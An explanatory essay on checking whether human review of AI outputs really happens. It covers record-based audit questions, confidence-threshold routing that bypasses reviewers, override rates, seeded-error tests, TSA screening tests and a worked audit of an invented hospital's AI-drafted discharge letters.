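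Green's evidence is a good reason not to assume that review works, but it sometimes does, as it did at the hotline. It therefore makes sense to check whether a particular reviewer has what the hotline staff had. Green would require government agencies to publish such evidence and get public approval before they adopt an algorithm. Elsewhere, an outsider usually has to ask for the evidence.

### Seven questions to ask

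Two recent proposals can help an outsider decide what to ask. In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) use "fictional human oversight" for arrangements like the insurance clerk's, in which the supposed reviewer can't in practice judge independently. They want organisations to check reviewers' time, evidence and authority, and also their expertise and whether anyone protects them when they object. Their paper is a perspective article with no new data, so it can't show how common such arrangements are.

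In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) present a framework and a form for documenting who oversees an AI system and how. They say oversight must be explicitly assigned to someone who can notice a problem and act on it. They tried the form on four examples, including hiring and automated insulin delivery. In the hiring example, writing down each person's role revealed that two designated overseers might each rely on the other. The form can therefore reveal a gap in the documented oversight, but Gaube and colleagues did not measure whether organisations that use it catch more errors.

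These ideas, and the failures in hospitals, software teams and insurers, suggest seven questions that an outsider can check against records.

| Question | Record to ask for | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Which outputs reach a person? | The number of outputs the system produced and the number that people signed off | The total may include only outputs that the software sent for review |
| Who is that person? | Sign-offs by individual, and a job description that includes the duty | Colleagues may share a login, or the software may add a name by itself |
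| What do they see? | A copy of the review screen, and a log of the files they opened | Somebody can open a file without reading it |
| How long do they have? | The time spent on each output, and the daily workload | An average can hide rushed approvals, and a screen can stay open over lunch |
| Can they refuse? | Every rejection, and what happened next | A manager may have reversed it, or reviewers may avoid refusing because it makes them miss a target |
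| Who covers absences? | The leave calendar, compared with the dates of sign-offs | The deputy on the rota may have no access to the queue |
| Who learns of errors found later? | Complaints and corrections, traced to the reviewer and to whoever maintains the system | There may be few complaints because people don't know where to send them |

Comparing records that different people keep for different purposes can help an outsider test the claim. A reviewer can easily click "approve" on 400 letters, but is unlikely to have altered payroll's record of their holiday. Some questions may have no record to check, such as whether the person who approved a code change understood it. In such cases, the outsider should treat the answer as unknown, however confident the organisation sounds.

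### Outputs that never reach the reviewer

Organisations often let software decide which outputs need a person's attention. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) gives data on how much that choice matters. Yorke set up OpenAI's GPT-4o in eight ways, for instance with different instructions, and had each version sort 1,200 questions to the British prime minister into 21 policy topics. The versions matched human coders' labels about equally often (68.2% to 70.3%).

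Yorke then applied the same rule to all eight versions, flagging an output for review if its confidence score was below 0.99. The rule would have sent 41.0% of one version's outputs to a person, but only 0.9% of another's, or about 11 of the 1,200. The table compares that second version, which wrote out its reasoning before answering, with Yorke's default.

| | Default version | Version that reasoned first |
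|---|---|---|
| All outputs that matched the human label | 69.6% | 68.5% |
| Outputs flagged for review | 36.0% | 0.9% |
| Unflagged outputs that matched the human label | 83.6% | 68.7% |

In the default version, about 365 labels differed from the human ones, and the rule would have let about 125 of those through without human review. In the other version, about 380 differed, and the rule would have let through about 370. Both organisations could truthfully say that a person checks every uncertain output.

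The routing was hypothetical, and no reviewers took part. The confidence score may also be unreliable for the version that reasoned first, because the procedure could pick up a score from before the final answer. But an organisation could make the same mistake without noticing, because the only sign would be a short review queue.

Reviewing only the outputs on which several AI systems disagree has a similar weakness. On 191 questions, all eight versions gave the same label, but it differed from the human coders' label, though the coders may have been wrong in some cases. A reviewer who saw only disagreements between versions would have seen none of the 191. Leaving out the questions on which the versions disagreed also raised the default version's measured accuracy from 69.6% to 79.0% without changing any labels. An outsider who hears that a system is 79% accurate should therefore ask which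 outputs the figure covers.

Yorke also read 37 UK and EU policy documents, which generally call for testing and human oversight but don't consistently call on organisations to report how outputs reach reviewers. The EU's duty to assign oversight does little for an output that the overseers never see. Yorke proposes a short record of the review rule, who assessed the system and which outputs the tests left out, but nobody has tested whether it would help.

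### What an override rate can show

Organisations sometimes cite their override rate, the share of outputs that reviewers change or reject, as proof that review is real. Suppose reviewers at a company change 20 of every 1,000 outputs, a rate of 2%. They caught every error if the AI made 20, but missed 80 if it made 100. The rate is the same either way, which is why Kasneci and Kasneci warn against confusing a good model with "ceremonial review".

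A high rate of overrides or edits is not reassuring by itself either. Green cites evidence that US judges often override an algorithm's recommendation to release a defendant, and that these overrides tend to make outcomes worse. Reviewers who know that an inspector will look at the rate can also raise it with trivial edits, such as moving a comma in every tenth letter.

To tell the two cases apart, the outsider can have an expert re-examine a random sample of approved outputs without telling the expert that anyone has approved them. In a sample of 200, the expert should find no errors in the first case and about 16 in the second. The expert should also check a sample of the overrides to see how many were improvements.

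### Seeded errors

If errors are rare, an expert re-examining approvals may have to read thousands of outputs to find a few. A quicker test is to place known mistakes, called seeded errors, among real outputs and measure how many the reviewers catch.

If reviewers catch 30 of 50 seeded errors, the estimated catch rate is 60%, but the sample is so small that the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 46% to 72%. If they caught 300 of 500, the interval would narrow to between 56% and 64%.

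The result can also help estimate how many real errors get through. Suppose the same reviewers corrected 90 real errors that month. If they catch 60% of real errors too, there were about 150, and about 60 reached somebody. Across the whole interval, the number missed ranges from about 35 to 105.

The tester can learn little about individual reviewers from this test. If ten reviewers each receive five of the seeded errors, one who catches three could have a true detection rate anywhere from 23% to 88%. The tester also has to count the correct outputs that reviewers reject, because reviewers who reject everything will catch all 50 errors.

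The hardest problem is making seeded errors resemble real ones. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of obvious errors, such as a dose of 5,000 milligrams instead of 50, and 20% of subtle ones, such as a plausible dose of the wrong drug. If a tester seeds 40 obvious errors and ten subtle ones, the reviewers will catch about 38 of the 50, or 76%. If the AI itself makes ten obvious errors and 40 subtle ones, the same reviewers will catch about 17 of the 50, or 34%.

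Testers can reuse real AI mistakes, but only those that somebody noticed, which were probably easier to find. Seeding many errors may make reviewers more alert than usual. Testers also need a reliable way to withdraw any seeded error that a reviewer approves, or the test could send a patient the wrong dose.

The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) tests its X-ray operators without endangering anyone. It projects images of weapons and other threats onto pictures of real passengers' bags, so an operator who misses one hasn't let the threat through. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, explains in *Aviation Security* that screeners who find less than a secret target percentage of the images in a month need remedial training.

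Even a routine test can leave an incomplete record. GAO (2016) found that the TSA's national database was missing some airports' results because of incompatible software and because results were not uploaded automatically. GAO recommended that airports enter the missing results by hand if necessary, and has since recorded the recommendation as implemented.

Projected images test only the person watching the X-ray screen. In 2015, government testers also tried to get through checkpoints with disabled handguns and simulated explosives hidden on their bodies. According to testimony read at a U.S. House of Representatives hearing, the failures involved technology and procedures as well as human error. A screener with a perfect score on projected images could not stop a weapon that went through the body scanner unnoticed.

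Covert tests have to stay secret, because if staff recognise the tester or warn one another, the results will look better than those of ordinary screening. HSToday reports that GAO recommended that the TSA examine what might affect the secrecy and consistency of the tests its officials run at airports.

### An audit of an invented hospital

Suppose a hospital uses AI to write discharge letters, which tell a patient's family doctor what happened and which drugs the patient now takes. The hospital states on its website that "all outputs are reviewed by staff". An inspector asks for its October records.

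The software wrote 6,000 letters, but only 4,200 have a sign-off. The other 1,800 concern day surgery. A doctor read those too until June, when a software update began sending "routine" letters without review, and nobody changed the website to reflect this.

The inspector next compares the sign-offs with the leave calendar and finds that one doctor apparently approved 110 letters during a fortnight abroad. The software approves any letter that has waited 48 hours and adds the assigned doctor's name. It did this to 300 letters in October. The rota lists a deputy for every doctor, but the deputies can't open one another's queues.

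Another 600 sign-offs came from a login that everyone on one ward shares. Of the 3,300 letters that the inspector can trace to one person, 1,800 were on the screen for less than 30 seconds, although each takes about two minutes to read. The review screen doesn't show the patient's medication chart, and the doctors opened the chart for only 900 of the remaining 1,500 letters.

| Letters in October | Number | Share of all letters |
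|---|---|---|
| Written by the software | 6,000 | 100% |
| With a sign-off | 4,200 | 70% |
| Signed by a person, not the timer | 3,900 | 65% |
| Traceable to one person | 3,300 | 55% |
| Also on screen for at least 30 seconds | 1,500 | 25% |
| Also checked with the medication chart open | 900 | 15% |

At least 35% of the letters had no reviewer at all, so the claim is false even on the most generous reading. Doctors may have properly reviewed more than the 15% of letters in the last row, since a doctor who prescribed the drugs that morning may not need the chart, and doctors on the ward with the shared login may read the letters carefully.

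The doctors can reject a draft, but they did so only 14 times. Rejecting one means writing the letter from scratch, which takes 15 minutes at the busiest time of the day. The inspector can't tell from the 14 rejections whether the drafts were good or the doctors were in a hurry, so the inspector arranges a seeded-error test with the hospital. Staff put a wrong drug or dose into 50 drafts before the doctors see them. The doctors catch 30 of the 50 errors, and staff hold back every approved test letter before it leaves the building.

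That 60% applies only to the 65% of letters that reach a doctor. If errors are equally common in all the letters, and the seeded errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones, the hospital catches 39% of all errors. It could raise that figure to 60% by sending every letter to a doctor who is at work, provided the extra letters don't make the doctors rush.

Family doctors had already reported 22 letters with medication errors that month. The hospital's complaints office corrected each letter and closed the file, but didn't tell any doctor who had signed it or the team that maintains the software. Eight of the 22 letters had no doctor's signature, and anyone who looked into the missing signatures would have been led to the June update.

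A patient can't demand these logs, but can ask the hospital how many letters the software wrote last month and how many of them a doctor signed in person. If the hospital doesn't know, it has no basis for saying that a doctor signed all of them.
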